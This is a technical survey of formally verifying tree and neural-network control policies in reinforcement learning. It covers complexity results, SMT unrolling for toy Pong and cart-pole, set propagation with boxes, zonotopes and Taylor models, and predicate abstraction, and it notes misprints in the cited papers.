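The deadline of $3.9 \times 10^{15}$ steps takes 52 digits to write in binary. Complexity theory measures running time against the length of the input, so simulating every step takes exponential time. In unary, with one tally mark per step, the deadline would be $3.9 \times 10^{15}$ symbols long, and simulating every step would take time roughly proportional to the length of the input.

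With a unary horizon and a single start state, one simulation is therefore enough to decide safety. With a whole set of start states, a violation is still easy to check but may be hard to find, because a single tree can encode a 3-SAT formula from the previous section by checking one clause per step. Let the start states have entries $x_1, \dots, x_n$ anywhere between 0 and 1, with $x_i > \tfrac12$ for "true", and add a counter $p$ that starts at 1. The tree uses $p$ to find the current clause and tests its three variables. If one of them satisfies the clause, the action adds 1 to $p$. Otherwise the action is zero and the state stops changing. If the formula has $m$ clauses and $p = m + 1$ is unsafe, some start state leads to a violation within $m$ steps exactly when the formula has a solution. Deciding whether a violation exists is therefore NP-complete, even though the tree has only $4m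 + 1$ leaves.

Bazille, Bournez and colleagues (2016), in *On The Complexity of Bounded Time and Precision Reachability*, prove a similar result for systems with only two state variables. These systems have continuous, piecewise affine dynamics. The state space is divided into regions, and in each one the next state is a linear function of the current state plus a constant. They encode the subset-sum problem, which is to decide whether some of a given list of whole numbers add up to a target. The digits of one variable record which numbers to include. Each step removes one digit and, if that digit marks its number for inclusion, adds the number to a running total in the other variable.

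Deciding whether any trajectory of these systems reaches a given region is NP-complete when the horizon is written in unary. The paper leaves open the case where it is written in binary. If the computer rounds every state down to a fixed number of binary digits, reachability is PSPACE-complete even without a horizon, since the rounded system has only finitely many states. Digital controllers and their simulators round in much the same way, so the undecidability comes partly from assuming exact arithmetic. However, there are still far too many rounded states to check one by one.

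### How the pieces multiply

The same difficulty affects a verifier that works with sets of states, because the number of sets it has to track can grow exponentially. If a set overlaps several leaves, the verifier has to split it, because each leaf applies a different action. With $L$ leaves, one set can become up to $L^k$ pieces after $k$ steps. The cart-pole tree, with three leaves, could produce 59,049 pieces in 10 steps and about $2.7 \times 10^{95}$ in 200. A tree with 385 leaves, like the smaller Pong tree, could produce about $7 \times 10^{25}$ in 10 steps.

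If the horizon has $b$ binary digits, $k$ can be close to $2^b$ and the bound is doubly exponential in $b$. Schilling and colleagues conjecture that no method that computes the whole reachable set can avoid this in the worst case. A yes-or-no answer takes fewer computational resources, because the guessing algorithm follows one trajectory at a time and never stores the pieces.

Many systems stay far below the bound. In the running example, where $x' = 0.9x + 0.5$ for $x \le 0$ and $x' = 0.9x - 0.5$ otherwise, the start interval $[-1, 1]$ lies across the threshold. The first step splits it into two pieces, which become $[-0.4, 0.5]$ and $(-0.5, 0.4]$. Both lie across the threshold, so the second step produces four pieces. After that, no piece splits again, because each stays at least 0.05 away from zero and moves across it as a whole. After 200 steps the bound is $2^{200}$, or about $1.6 \times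 10^{60}$, but there are still only four pieces. In the experience of Schilling and colleagues, how often the reachable set lies across a threshold matters more than the size of the tree.

### Trees with linear leaves

If the dynamics are linear and the leaves hold linear functions or constants, the closed loop is a piecewise-affine system. Blondel, Bournez and colleagues (2000) prove in *Deciding stability and mortality of piecewise affine dynamical systems* that global stability is undecidable for such systems, even with only two state variables.

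They too simulate a two-counter machine, but inside a bounded box. A counter value $w$ is stored as a number $x$ between $1 - 2^{-w}$ and $1 - 2^{-(w+1)}$. Adding 1 to the counter halves the distance from $x$ to 1, and subtracting 1 doubles it. For example, $x = 0.9$ stands for 3, because it is between 0.875 and 0.9375. Halving the distance gives 0.95, which stands for 4. The counter is zero exactly when $x < \tfrac12$, which a single threshold can test. The second counter and the machine's internal state share the other variable. All the regions are boxes, so an axis-aligned tree with linear leaves can represent the system, apart from which side of each threshold includes the boundary. Bounding the state no longer helps, because multiplication can pack any amount of information into the digits of a bounded number.

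Stability concerns every start state, so the proof must show that no algorithm can decide whether a machine halts from every configuration. Blondel and colleagues take a machine and build a second one that simulates it from a fixed start, with a limit on the number of steps. Whenever the second machine reaches the limit, it restarts the simulation with a larger one. If the original machine halts from the fixed start, the limit eventually becomes large enough for the second machine to halt, whatever configuration it began in. Otherwise, the second machine restarts forever.

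Blondel, Bournez and colleagues (1999) prove undecidability even for continuous piecewise-affine systems with three variables, so the jumps at a tree's thresholds are not the cause. Stability is decidable for a continuous system with one variable. Such a system, with update function $f$, is stable exactly when $f(0) = 0$, both $f(x)$ and $f(f(x))$ are less than $x$ for every $x > 0$, and both are greater than $x$ for every $x < 0$. The paper from 2000 leaves the one-variable case open if the function may jump, as a tree's usually does. In 2016 Bazille and colleagues still listed reachability with one variable as an open problem.

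### Networks in the loop

Neural networks are no better off. Korda (2021), in *Stability and performance verification of dynamical systems controlled by neural networks*, starts from "saturated" linear systems, which multiply the state by a matrix and then clip every entry to the range from $-1$ to 1. Their stability is undecidable, another of the results from 1999. Two ReLU units per entry do the clipping:

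$$\text{sat}(z) = \text{ReLU}(z + 1) - \text{ReLU}(z - 1) - 1.$$

A network with one hidden layer can therefore reproduce any such system, and no algorithm can decide stability for all linear systems under ReLU control. Korda also gives a method that searches for a Lyapunov function. If the search fails, a larger one might still succeed, and undecidability implies that no formula can determine in advance how large a search is needed.

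Undecidability also affects model predictive control, a standard industrial method that chooses each action by solving a small optimisation problem over the predicted next steps. Löfberg (2026), in *The Global Asymptotic Stability Problem for Linear MPC Is Undecidable*, proves that global asymptotic stability is undecidable for linear systems under this method, even if the controller looks only one step ahead. He notes that this does not follow from the undecidability result for general piecewise-affine systems, since a problem may become decidable when restricted to a smaller class. Schilling and colleagues needed a separate proof for trees with constant leaves for the same reason.

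Their proof also works for networks. Its states are whole numbers, and on whole numbers $\text{ReLU}(x - c) - \text{ReLU}(x - c - 1)$ is 0 if $x \le c$ and 1 otherwise (for a whole number $c$), so a network of polynomial size can carry out the tree's tests. For the dynamics $x_{t+1} = x_t + u$, the difficulty of finding a violation compares as follows:

| | Axis-aligned tree | ReLU network |
|---|---|---|
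| One decision | linear time | NP-complete |
| Set of start states, horizon in unary | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Horizon in binary | PSPACE-complete | at least as hard |
| No horizon | undecidable | undecidable |

If the dynamics are linear, a verifier can decide whether a tree with $L$ leaves is safe over $k$ steps by solving roughly $L^k$ linear programs, one per step for each sequence of $k$ leaves. For any small, fixed $k$, that number is polynomial in $L$, whereas a network can require an exponential search even for $k = 1$. The tree loses this advantage once the horizon is part of the input. Over long runs, a tree can even be harder to verify than a network, because it may choose very different actions on either side of a threshold. A network's output changes continuously with the state, so, as Schilling and colleagues note, neighbouring states usually receive similar actions and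 tend to stay together.

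## Correctness proofs in simple games by unrolling the steps

An SMT solver can often avoid checking every sequence of leaves separately, because one contradiction may rule out a huge number of sequences at once. The standard way to use such a solver is bounded model checking, which writes out every step of the closed loop, up to a fixed horizon, as one long formula. Bastani and colleagues used this method to prove that a small tree never loses a simplified game of Pong.

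### One copy of the state per step

In the running example, a formula for two steps has three variables, $x_0$, $x_1$ and $x_2$. It requires $-1 \le x_0 \le 1$, because the run begins in the start interval. The tree and the dynamics together determine the next state:

$$(x_0 \le 0 \Rightarrow x_1 = 0.9x_0 + 0.5) \ \land\ (x_0 > 0 \Rightarrow x_1 = 0.9x_0 - 0.5).$$

The same constraint, with every index raised by one, links $x_1$ to $x_2$. Finally, the formula requires $|x_1| > 1$ or $|x_2| > 1$, which is the negation of the safety property. Both $x_1$ and $x_2$ always lie between $-0.5$ and $0.5$, so no values satisfy the whole formula. The system is therefore safe for two steps.

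The method works the same way whenever the closed loop is piecewise linear. Let $R_1, \dots, R_m$ be the regions, with next state $A_i s + b_i$ in region $R_i$. The constraint for step $t$ is

$$\varphi_t = \bigwedge_{i=1}^{m} \left( s_{t-1} \in R_i \Rightarrow s_t = A_i s_{t-1} + b_i \right).$$

The state $s_{t-1}$ lies in exactly one region. The implication for that region fixes $s_t$, and the other implications hold because their "if" parts are false.

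Bastani and colleagues print this formula with "or" between the implications, which makes it true for any two states. In the example, when $x_0 = 0.4$, the implication that begins with $x_0 \le 0$ is true because its "if" part is false, and that makes the whole formula true. The solver could then set $x_1$ to 1,000 and report a violation. A programmer who reproduced the work for the Safe RL Team's website noticed the mistake and confirmed by experiment that the formula needs "and".

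The misprint does not cast doubt on the published proofs. Dropping constraints can only add to the failures the solver finds, so it can cause false alarms but not a false proof. With the printed formula, the solver would have found a "failure" for every policy, and Bastani and colleagues could not have obtained any proofs.

### The size of the formula

The formula contains one copy of the policy per step, so its length is proportional to the horizon times the number of leaves. The number of leaf sequences still grows exponentially, but the solver does not list them. It picks a leaf for some steps and checks whether the resulting linear constraints contradict each other. If they do, it records the combination of leaves that caused the contradiction and skips every sequence that contains it.

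Alizadeh Alamdari, Avni and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Methods with a Touch of Magic*, compared formulas for trees and networks on a task in which a taxi collects three passengers on a 10-by-10 grid. They trained a network with hidden layers of 200 and 100 ReLU units and distilled it into a forest of five trees, each at most 10 tests deep. With the forest, the SMT solver Z3 took 0.25 to 0.49 seconds on average to find a run of six to nine steps with a requested property. With the network, it had not found a two-step run after 20 minutes. Even with a fixed start state, the two-step search took about four and a half minutes. Z3 is a general-purpose solver, so this comparison does not show what a specialised network verifier could do.

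Whenever the taxi collects a passenger, the passenger reappears at a random place. The formula leaves the new position open, so the solver may choose any position, however unlikely. A proof would therefore cover every possible outcome without using probabilities.

Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues also used a finite run to demonstrate a failure that lasts forever. They asked for a run in which the taxi returns to its starting cell and no passenger has moved. The final state of such a run equals its first state, and nothing random has happened in between, so the taxi will repeat the same loop without ever collecting anyone. Z3 found such a run, and another in which the taxi hits a wall, although neither failure had occurred in numerous simulations. (The runs are failures of the forest, and the network does not always share them.)

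### A game of Pong that the tree never loses

In the toy version of Pong, a ball bounces around a screen 30 units wide and 20 high. A wall replaces the opponent, and the player moves a paddle along the bottom. The five state variables are the ball's position $(x, y)$, its velocity $(v_x, v_y)$ and the paddle's position $x_p$. The actions are "left", "right" and "stay". There is no friction, and a bounce only reverses the sign of $v_x$ or $v_y$, so the dynamics are exactly piecewise linear. The player loses if the ball reaches the bottom at least $L = 4$ units from the paddle's centre.

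A check over a fixed number of steps can prove that the tree never loses because the ball keeps coming back. Let $Y_0$ be the set of states with the ball in the upper half of the screen, $10 \le y \le 20$. Bastani and colleagues assume that the ball's vertical speed is at least $v_{\min} = 1$ and at most 2. A full round trip from top to bottom and back covers 40 units of height, so it takes at most

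$$t_{\max} = \left\lceil \frac{2\,y_{\max}}{v_{\min}} \right\rceil = \left\lceil \frac{2 \cdot 20}{1} \right\rceil = 40 \text{ steps.}$$

The proof must show that a ball starting anywhere in $Y_0$ is in $Y_0$ again at some point within the next 40 steps. Many starts satisfy this after one step. For example, a ball falling from a height of 15 is still in the upper half at the next step. The difficult starts are those where the ball is about to leave $Y_0$.

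The game ends when the paddle misses the ball, so a lost ball never returns to the upper half. If the property holds, the tree cannot lose before the next return. The state is then in $Y_0$ again, so the same proof covers the next 40 steps, and so on indefinitely. Bastani and colleagues call the property an inductive invariant. In the stricter sense used earlier, the invariant is the set of all states that the game passes through between visits to $Y_0$, not $Y_0$ itself, because the ball leaves $Y_0$.

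They simplified the formula further by starting only with falling balls and requiring only that the ball move upwards at some later point. A rising ball bounces off the top and falls back through the upper half without touching the paddle.

The original network had about 600 neurons and averaged the maximum reward of 250 over 50 games, earning one point per time step. VIPER distilled it into a tree with 31 nodes (15 tests and 16 leaves) that also played perfectly. Over 40 steps, the tree has $16^{40}$, or about $1.5 \times 10^{48}$, possible sequences of leaves.

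Z3 found a counterexample in which the ball starts near the edge of the screen (the right edge, according to Bastani and colleagues' conference slides). From there, the paddle moves back and forth and may miss the ball. The original network does not fail from this start, though it may fail from others.

Bastani and colleagues studied the counterexample and found a region of states where the tree chose a clearly bad action. They added a test at the top of the tree that selects a safer action there. Separately, they left the tree unchanged and lengthened the paddle by one unit, to $L = 4.5$. With either change, Z3 proved in just under 5 seconds that the tree never loses. The longer paddle changes the game, however, so that proof does not apply to the original one. They made both repairs by hand and left automatic repair to future work.

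The paper's description of the game omits the paddle's speed, which the result depends on. Suppose the ball is at the right edge at a height of 10, falling straight down at 2 units per step, and the paddle is at the far left. The ball lands after 5 steps, so the paddle must move more than 26 units in that time, or 5.2 per step. With a slower paddle, no policy could win from every state in $Y_0$. The proof therefore requires either a fast paddle or a limit on where the paddle may start. With such a limit, the paddle must also be back within it each time the cycle restarts.

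In the Safe RL Team's reproduction, the ball and paddle both start in the centre. With a paddle speed of 1, many balls were impossible to catch, and the programmer calculated that the speed had to be at least 1.5. The reproduction splits the step constraint into two parts. One uses the tree to calculate the paddle's next position, and the other uses the game's rules to calculate the ball's, which avoids listing every combination of a leaf and a bounce. The whole check takes fewer than 300 lines of code and ran in about 38 seconds on a laptop, for a considerably larger tree.

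### Why the Atari game has no such proof

VIPER's tree for Atari Pong reads positions and speeds extracted from the screen, so its tests could go into a formula in the same way. The formula would also need the game's dynamics, including how the paddle responds to a command and how the computer opponent moves. Bastani and colleagues had no equations for these. They could run the game, but that gives the next state for only one state at a time, and a proof must cover all states in a region at once. Without the dynamics, the formula would not link one state to the next, so the solver could return a made-up losing run for any policy, as it could with the misprinted "or".

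A NeurIPS reviewer noted that correctness and stability proofs both require known dynamics. Bastani and colleagues consider this reasonable because engineers have models of most real robots, including the walking robot ATLAS. For Atari Pong, one could fit a model to recorded games, but the proof would then be about the fitted model.

### Ten steps of cart-pole

Bastani and colleagues also applied the method to cart-pole, with a policy that keeps the pole upright while driving the cart to the right. A tree with a single test achieved the maximum reward of 200. Z3 proved in 1.5 seconds that the pole's angle stays within a limit $y_0$ for every starting state in the box $[-0.05, 0.05]^4$.

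This proof covers much less than the one for toy Pong. Its horizon is ten steps, or a fifth of a second in the standard version of the task. A ten-step check can reveal a very bad policy, since a constant push in one direction topples the pole in about that time, but a tree could pass the check and still let the pole fall later in the episode. The argument from toy Pong does not carry over directly, because the cart keeps moving to the right and never returns to the start box.

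The equations of cart-pole are also nonlinear, so Bastani and colleagues replaced them with a linear approximation, $f(s, a) \approx As + Ba$. This approximation is accurate while the pole is nearly upright, but it may be slightly wrong in either direction, so the proof strictly holds only for the linear model. They suggest that piecewise-linear upper and lower bounds on the true dynamics would make the proof valid for the original equations, and that an invariant set would remove the ten-step limit.

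The printed cart-pole formula contains another wrong connective. It joins "the start state is in the box" and "the angle stays within its limit" with "and", but the first condition should imply the second. Any start state outside the box violates the printed version, so the solver would always report a counterexample, and the misprint could again cause only false alarms.

### Mixtures of trees

Axis-aligned trees need many leaves to follow a slanted boundary. *MoËT* (Vasic, Petrovic and colleagues, 2019) reduces this problem by dividing the state space among several trees, called experts. A gate gives each expert $e$ a score $\theta_e^T s$, a weighted sum of the state's entries, and the expert with the highest score chooses the action. The boundaries between experts can therefore run in any direction. In a grid world where the correct action changes at the diagonal, VIPER's tree grew from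 9 nodes on a 5-by-5 grid to 21 on a 10-by-10 grid, while two experts, each a single leaf, were enough for every size.

During training, the gate converts the scores into probabilities,

$$\frac{\exp(\theta_e^T s)}{\sum_j \exp(\theta_j^T s)}.$$

SMT solvers have no efficient method for exponentials. But the denominator is the same for every expert, and the exponential function is increasing, so the most probable expert is the one with the highest score. For $E$ experts, the statement "expert $e$ decides" becomes $E - 1$ linear inequalities, which Z3 can handle. This works only if one expert decides alone. Vasic and colleagues also trained mixtures that average the experts' votes, where the probabilities matter, but they did not verify those mixtures.

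On cart-pole, one of the best mixtures reduces to a single rule, which pushes right if

$$2.18x + 7.22v + 20.64\theta + 25.33\omega > -1$$

and left otherwise. It agreed with the original network in over 99 per cent of decisions, compared with 97 per cent for the best VIPER tree, which was six tests deep. Vasic and colleagues checked their mixtures against the same ten-step property with the same kind of linear approximation, and all of them passed. With two experts, a check took between 5.5 and 11.7 seconds. With eight it took up to 336 seconds, and the depth of the trees then made little difference. The mixtures' clearest gain in reward was on a simulated moon lander, where the best one earned over 260 and the best VIPER tree about 215, but the proofs cover only cart-pole.

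### Unrolling a few steps at a time

Longer horizons need more copies of the policy in the formula, and copies of a neural network can quickly make it too hard to solve. *Equivalent and Compact Representations of Neural Network Controllers With Decision Trees* gives this as a reason for converting the network into a tree. Its method also limits the length of each formula by unrolling only a few steps, enclosing all the states reachable by then in a box, and using that box as the start set for the next few steps. This keeps the formulas short for any horizon, but the box is an over-approximation, so a failure found after the first few steps may be a false alarm.

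## Following sets of states through a tree controller

A verifier can also follow whole sets of states through the run without a solver, a technique called set propagation. *Set Propagation Techniques for Reachability Analysis* (Althoff, Frehse and Girard, 2021) reviews its many forms. All of them propagate the set of start states through the dynamics step by step, over-approximating the reachable states at each step. According to *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026), much recent work on verifying learned policies uses set propagation because it scales well.

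For a tree policy, one round of the loop has four steps:

1. Cut the current sets at the tree's thresholds, so that each piece has a single action.
2. Push each piece through the dynamics under its action.
3. Drop pieces that lie inside other pieces, or merge several pieces into one larger set.
4. Check whether any piece overlaps the unsafe states. If none does, begin the next round.

### One round proves the example safe

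The first step of the running example turns the start interval $[-1, 1]$ into the two pieces $[-0.4, 0.5]$ and $(-0.5, 0.4]$. Their union is $(-0.5, 0.5]$, which lies inside $[-1, 1]$. A step from $[-1, 1]$ therefore always ends in $[-1, 1]$, so this interval is an inductive invariant. It contains no unsafe states, so the system is safe forever.

The proof is less direct if the run starts in the smaller interval $[-0.1, 0.1]$. The first round gives two pieces, $[0.41, 0.5]$ and $(-0.5, -0.41]$, both outside the start set. The process never ends, because the states settle towards a cycle between about $-0.26$ and $0.26$, and each round adds some states that are closer to the cycle than any before. Merging the first two pieces into the smallest interval that contains both, $(-0.5, 0.5]$, solves this because the next round adds nothing to it.

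The merged interval also contains 0, although the system never comes closer to 0 than 0.05 after the start. If states near 0 became unsafe after the first step, merging would cause a false alarm.

### Boxes, zonotopes and Taylor models

With several state variables, the verifier must represent sets of states with some shape, and the simplest is a box. A tree's thresholds cut a box exactly into smaller boxes, but the dynamics rarely turn a box into another box. Interval arithmetic therefore encloses the result in a new box by bounding each variable separately, which loses any relation between the variables.

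The loss can grow quickly. If the dynamics rotate a two-entry state by 45 degrees per step, a square becomes a diamond, and the smallest box around the diamond is $\sqrt{2}$ times as wide. After eight steps every state is back where it began, but the box is $(\sqrt{2})^8 = 16$ times too wide in each direction. This growth is called the "wrapping effect". *Sparse Polynomial Zonotopes* (2019) notes that one often has to split the boxes to reduce it.

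A zonotope has a centre $c$ and a list of vectors $g_1, \dots, g_m$, called generators. It contains all points

$$c + \xi_1 g_1 + \dots + \xi_m g_m \quad \text{with } -1 \le \xi_i \le 1.$$

A linear map acts on a zonotope's centre and on each generator, so the result is exact and is also a zonotope. A rotated square, for example, can be represented without approximation. With zonotopes, precision is lost at the tree's thresholds. Cutting the rotated square along a diagonal leaves triangles, which aren't zonotopes because every zonotope is symmetric about its centre. The verifier has to enclose each triangle in a larger zonotope.

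A Taylor model is a polynomial plus an interval that bounds the remaining error. Schilling and colleagues give the example $x^2 - x + 1$ for $x$ between $-1$ and $1$, with the error interval $[-0.5, 0.5]$. The polynomial ranges from 0.75 to 3, so adding the error gives the set $[0.25, 3.5]$. Interval arithmetic treats the two occurrences of $x$ as unrelated and gives the wider set $[-0.5, 3.5]$. Taylor models can also describe curved sets, which suits nonlinear dynamics.

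Cutting a curved set at a threshold is hard, so Schilling and colleagues first replace the set with the smallest box they can compute around it. Each cut therefore loses the relations between entries that the polynomial described.

| Shape | Cut at a threshold | Linear dynamics | Nonlinear dynamics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box | exact | loses relations between entries | loses relations between entries |
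| Zonotope | needs a larger zonotope | exact | needs a linear approximation with an error bound |
| Taylor model | needs a box in practice | polynomial part exact | close, with a small error interval |

Other shapes can be cut without this loss. The family in *Constrained Polynomial Zonotopes* (2020) is closed under all the usual operations, including intersection, and Schilling and colleagues plan to try it. *Hybrid Polynomial Zonotopes* (2025) gives an explicit formula for cutting a set along a plane. However, these shapes make the safety check harder. *On the Difficulty of Intersection Checking with Polynomial Zonotopes* (2023) proves that deciding whether such a set touches the unsafe states is NP-hard, even if a single linear inequality describes those states.

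### What happens between two readings

The quadrotor can leave its corridor between two readings of the state. For example, suppose a vehicle drifts towards the wall of a corridor at speed 1, and the policy applies a deceleration of 10 for a control period of 0.2. After time $t$, the vehicle has moved $t - 5t^2$ towards the wall. This is 0 at both readings, $t = 0$ and $t = 0.2$, but 0.05 halfway between them. If the wall is 0.04 away, the vehicle hits it, but an analysis of the readings alone would miss the collision because they show no movement.

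Schilling and colleagues' algorithm therefore computes two sets per control period. It starts with a set of states and one action, and builds a Taylor model $P(t)$ that depends on time and the start state. Substituting the whole interval $[0, \tau]$ for $t$ gives a set that covers every moment of the period, and the algorithm checks this set against the unsafe states. Substituting $t = \tau$ gives the states at the next reading, which the algorithm then passes to the tree.

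At each test $x_i \le c$, the algorithm checks the set's lower and upper bounds on $x_i$. If the whole set passes the test, it goes left, and if the whole set fails, it goes right. The algorithm splits a set only if it lies across the threshold, and it can skip the split if all the leaves that the set reaches hold the same action. Avoiding splits improves precision because they cause most of the error.

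A general-purpose tool cannot take these shortcuts. Schilling and colleagues translated their systems into hybrid automata, a standard format for systems that mix continuous motion with sudden switches, and gave them to JuliaReach. On cart-pole, JuliaReach handled the first four of 25 control periods in 22 seconds. In the fifth, it had to cut a set for the first time and could not continue.

### Proofs without a time limit

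The same algorithm can sometimes prove that the system stays safe forever. At the start of each control period, it checks whether the new sets lie inside the union of the sets from earlier periods. If they do, the algorithm has already followed all those states onwards, so no new states can appear. This is called a fixpoint, and in the running example the algorithm finds one in the first round.

Testing whether one set lies inside others is easy for boxes but difficult for Taylor models, so the implementation looks for a fixpoint only after a cut, when the sets are boxes.

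On cart-pole, this was enough to prove that the two-test tree keeps the pole within 0.06 radians of upright for 25 control periods, and a fixpoint extends the result to unlimited time. (The paper's main text gives the limit as 0.06 degrees, but the start angles alone go up to 0.05 radians, or almost 3 degrees.) The algorithm found the fixpoint only for the angle and the angular velocity. These two variables form a closed system because the tree reads nothing else and the pole's equations contain neither the position nor the speed of the cart. The proof therefore doesn't rule out the cart rolling off the end of its track while the pole stays up.

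### Results for four systems

Schilling and colleagues distilled small trees for three standard control tasks and a larger one for the quadrotor. The paper's results table and its running text give different times for the same proofs:

| System | Nodes in the tree | What the proof shows | Time in the table | Time in the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadrotor | 177 | stays in the corridor and reaches its end within 30 control periods | 84 s | 6.5 min |
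| Cart-pole | 5 | pole stays within 0.06 radians forever | 15 s | 40 s |
| Acrobot, first tree | 7 | free end swings up to the goal height | 101 s | 100 s |
| Acrobot, second tree | 9 | free end swings up to the goal height | 113 s | 112 s |
| Mountain car | 9 | car reaches the hilltop within 132 steps | 7 s | 16 s |

The table's figures are averages over ten runs on a laptop. The paper does not explain the differences, which are large for the quadrotor and negligible for the acrobot, a two-link arm that has to swing itself up.

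The quadrotor has six state variables, three for position and three for velocity. Its tree imitates a neural network that Ivanov and colleagues had verified in 2019. They had to divide the start set into 16 parts to limit the approximation error, and each part took between 10 and 59 minutes. The tree needed no such division, and even its slower time of 6.5 minutes is well below the network's total of at least 2 hours and 40 minutes, although the two groups used different tools and probably different computers.

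For the acrobot, the start set consists of a single point and a square 0.001 radians wide, with both links at rest. The proof covers only these states. Schilling and colleagues also tried cart-pole with the pole initially hanging down, but their first attempt at a proof failed.

### Training on the failures a verifier finds

If a proof fails, VESPA, the method of König and colleagues, trains the tree further using the states that caused the failure. The trees come from SYMPOL, which trains a tree directly by reinforcement learning instead of distilling it from a network. They are up to seven tests deep, so they can have as many as 128 leaves.

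The verifier follows the four-step loop above. It never merges sets into larger ones, but it drops duplicates and any set inside another with the same latest action. In the running example, starting from $[-1, 1]$, two of the four pieces after the second step lie inside the other two, so only two remain. The verifier uses boxes for cart-pole, where the trees switch actions often and exact cuts matter most. It uses zonotopes for the mountain car, because position and speed depend strongly on each other. It rounds all limits outwards, so rounding errors cannot invalidate a proof.

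An unsafe set is a poor place to start training because the pole has already fallen, so VESPA records the actions that led to each set and runs the dynamics backwards to earlier states. In the running example, the backward step is $x = (x' - a)/0.9$. If the actions $-0.5$ and then $+0.5$ led to the state 0.374, the previous state was $-0.14$ and the one before it was 0.4. Without the record, VESPA could not tell whether $-0.14$ came from 0.4 under the action $-0.5$ or from about $-0.71$ under the action $+0.5$. VESPA goes back ten steps for cart-pole. For the mountain car it goes back to the start, because the error that made the car miss the hilltop may have occurred at any time.

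The next round of training starts half of its episodes in these traced-back regions and half in ordinary start states. Each round lasts 100,000 steps. VESPA then verifies the new tree and keeps it only if the proof covers at least as many steps as before (for the mountain car, only if it covers more start states). König and colleagues compared this with a baseline that runs the same loop except that every episode starts in ordinary start states.

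On cart-pole, the verifier initially proved a mean of 63.8 safe steps. With VESPA's traced-back regions, the mean rose to at least 85.1 after two rounds, while the baseline took ten rounds to reach that level. The final means were at least 92.7 for VESPA and 85.2 for the baseline. These are lower bounds because the verifier ran out of memory in 40 of the 48 VESPA runs and 26 of the 48 baseline runs. No run reached the full 200 steps.

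The mean reward fell from 496 to 423 out of 500, compared with 477 for the baseline. This reward counts safe steps, so the trees with longer proofs failed earlier on average. König and colleagues think this is likely because training episodes ended at step 200, while the reward is counted over 500 steps. The median was still 492, so a minority of bad trees accounts for most of the drop.

The number of proven steps also depends on the verifier's precision. For a typical box, one step adds at most 0.02 per cent to the width, but a box that barely crosses a threshold produces an extra piece with the wrong action, and this piece may drift far away. König and colleagues tested this effect by dividing the part of the start set that led to the first violation into 16 smaller boxes. In 16 of 21 cases, every smaller box was safe beyond the step where the violation had appeared. Most of these first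 violations were therefore false alarms at that step. They still helped training, perhaps because the same states lead to real failures a little later.

The mountain-car results are more conclusive. At first, the verifier could prove that the car reaches the hilltop within 200 steps from only 55.7 per cent of start positions on average. After at most five rounds, 53 of 60 runs had produced a tree with a proof for every start position, and the mean reward had risen from 84 to 92. The baseline did so in 46 of 60 runs with the same gain in reward, so most of the improvement came from further training and repeated verification, and less from the traced-back regions.

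False alarms were rare in a separate check with a coarser division of the start positions, where 2,698 of the 2,737 regions without a proof contained a simulated trajectory that missed the hilltop. However, the 60 runs began from only six different trees, because König and colleagues used each tree with and without its redundant branches and repeated the training five times.

### Grouping states by yes-or-no questions

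Set propagation follows sets of states forward in time, while predicate abstraction first divides the whole state space into groups using yes-or-no questions called predicates. States with the same answers to all the questions belong to the same group. The verifier draws an arrow from group $A$ to group $B$ if the policy moves at least one state in $A$ to a state in $B$. If no path of arrows leads from a start group to an unsafe group, the system stays safe forever.

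For the running example, the questions "is $|x| \le 1$?" and "is $x \le 0$?" are enough. They split the safe range into a left group and a right group, each with an arrow to itself and to the other. No arrow leads out of the safe range, because every state in either group moves to a point between $-0.5$ and $0.5$.

A path to an unsafe group may be a false alarm, since each arrow may rely on a different state. The verifier then adds questions to separate those states and tries again.

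Jain, Cascioli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Verification of Tree-Ensemble Policies via Predicate Abstraction*, apply this method to policies that score each action by summing the outputs of up to 30 trees. To decide whether to draw an arrow from $A$ to $B$, they use Veritas, a search tool for tree ensembles, to check whether $A$ contains a state where the ensemble selects a given action and that action leads to $B$ in one step.

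Veritas accepts only box-shaped conditions, but the rules of the environment often relate several variables, as in $y - x = 3$. Jain and colleagues turn such a rule into extra trees. Let $\nu_{\max}$ and $\nu_{\min}$ be upper and lower bounds on the score of any action. Wherever a state breaks the rule, for example at $x = 1$, $y = 3$, the extra trees add the penalty $\nu_{\min} - \nu_{\max}$ to the score of the action in question. That score is then at most $\nu_{\min}$, so it can't exceed the score of any other action, and Veritas finds only states that obey the rule. The number of extra trees grows exponentially with the number of variables in the rule, so this works only for rules with few variables.

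The experiments cover block stacking, parcel transport, a logistics problem from Airbus and a wheeled robot. Veritas was at least ten times faster than the general solvers Z3 and Gurobi, except on the smallest block-stacking problems. The ensembles imitated neural networks, and in all but one case verifying the ensemble took less time than verifying its network, often by several orders of magnitude. Some proofs for ensembles took seconds, while the check of the corresponding network was still unfinished after 12 hours. The ensembles usually earned about as much reward as the networks, except sometimes on the Airbus problem.

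In the robot task, the robot must never drive into a wall that is $K$ steps ahead. One of the networks drives it into the wall. The ensembles trained to imitate that network are safe because they turn at the last step instead of driving forward. Jain and colleagues call this a coincidence, since nothing in the training rewarded the difference.

### Linear rules on a grid

These results might mean that trees are easier to verify only because they divide the state space into a few boxes with a simple rule in each, in which case any policy with that structure would be easy to verify. Tian, Zhi and colleagues (2023) provide evidence for this explanation in *Boosting Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning via Piece-wise Linear Decision Neural Networks*, because their policies are neural networks rather than trees.

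The network's first layer replaces the state with the limits of the grid box that contains it. The remaining layers see only these limits, so they produce the same numbers $b, c_1, \dots, c_n$ for every state in the box. The action is

$$a = b + c_1 x_1 + \dots + c_n x_n,$$

which is linear within each box. Standard reinforcement learning algorithms can train such a network. Afterwards, one evaluation per box reveals all the linear rules, and the verifier no longer needs the network.

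Tian and colleagues compared these grid policies with ordinary networks on eight control tasks. They checked the ordinary networks with Polar and Verisig 2.0, verifiers that approximate the network with a polynomial at every step. They verified the grid policies in all 26 test cases, while Polar verified the ordinary networks in 20 and Verisig in 9. In one task with a network of four layers of 200 units, verification took 3.3 seconds for the grid policy, 157 seconds with Polar and 1,443 seconds with Verisig. Network size made almost no difference to verifying the grid policies, because the proof uses only the extracted rules. Both kinds of policy earned similar rewards, but Tian and colleagues trained them separately, so the policies in each comparison behave differently.

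The grids were very coarse. Cart-pole needed 16 boxes with linear rules, or 254 with constant actions. A quadrotor model with 12 state variables needed 412 boxes with constant actions but only one with a linear rule, so the verified policy is a single linear formula. The verifier followed this policy for 15 steps in under 18 minutes, while Polar and Verisig had completed only two steps of the ordinary network after two hours.

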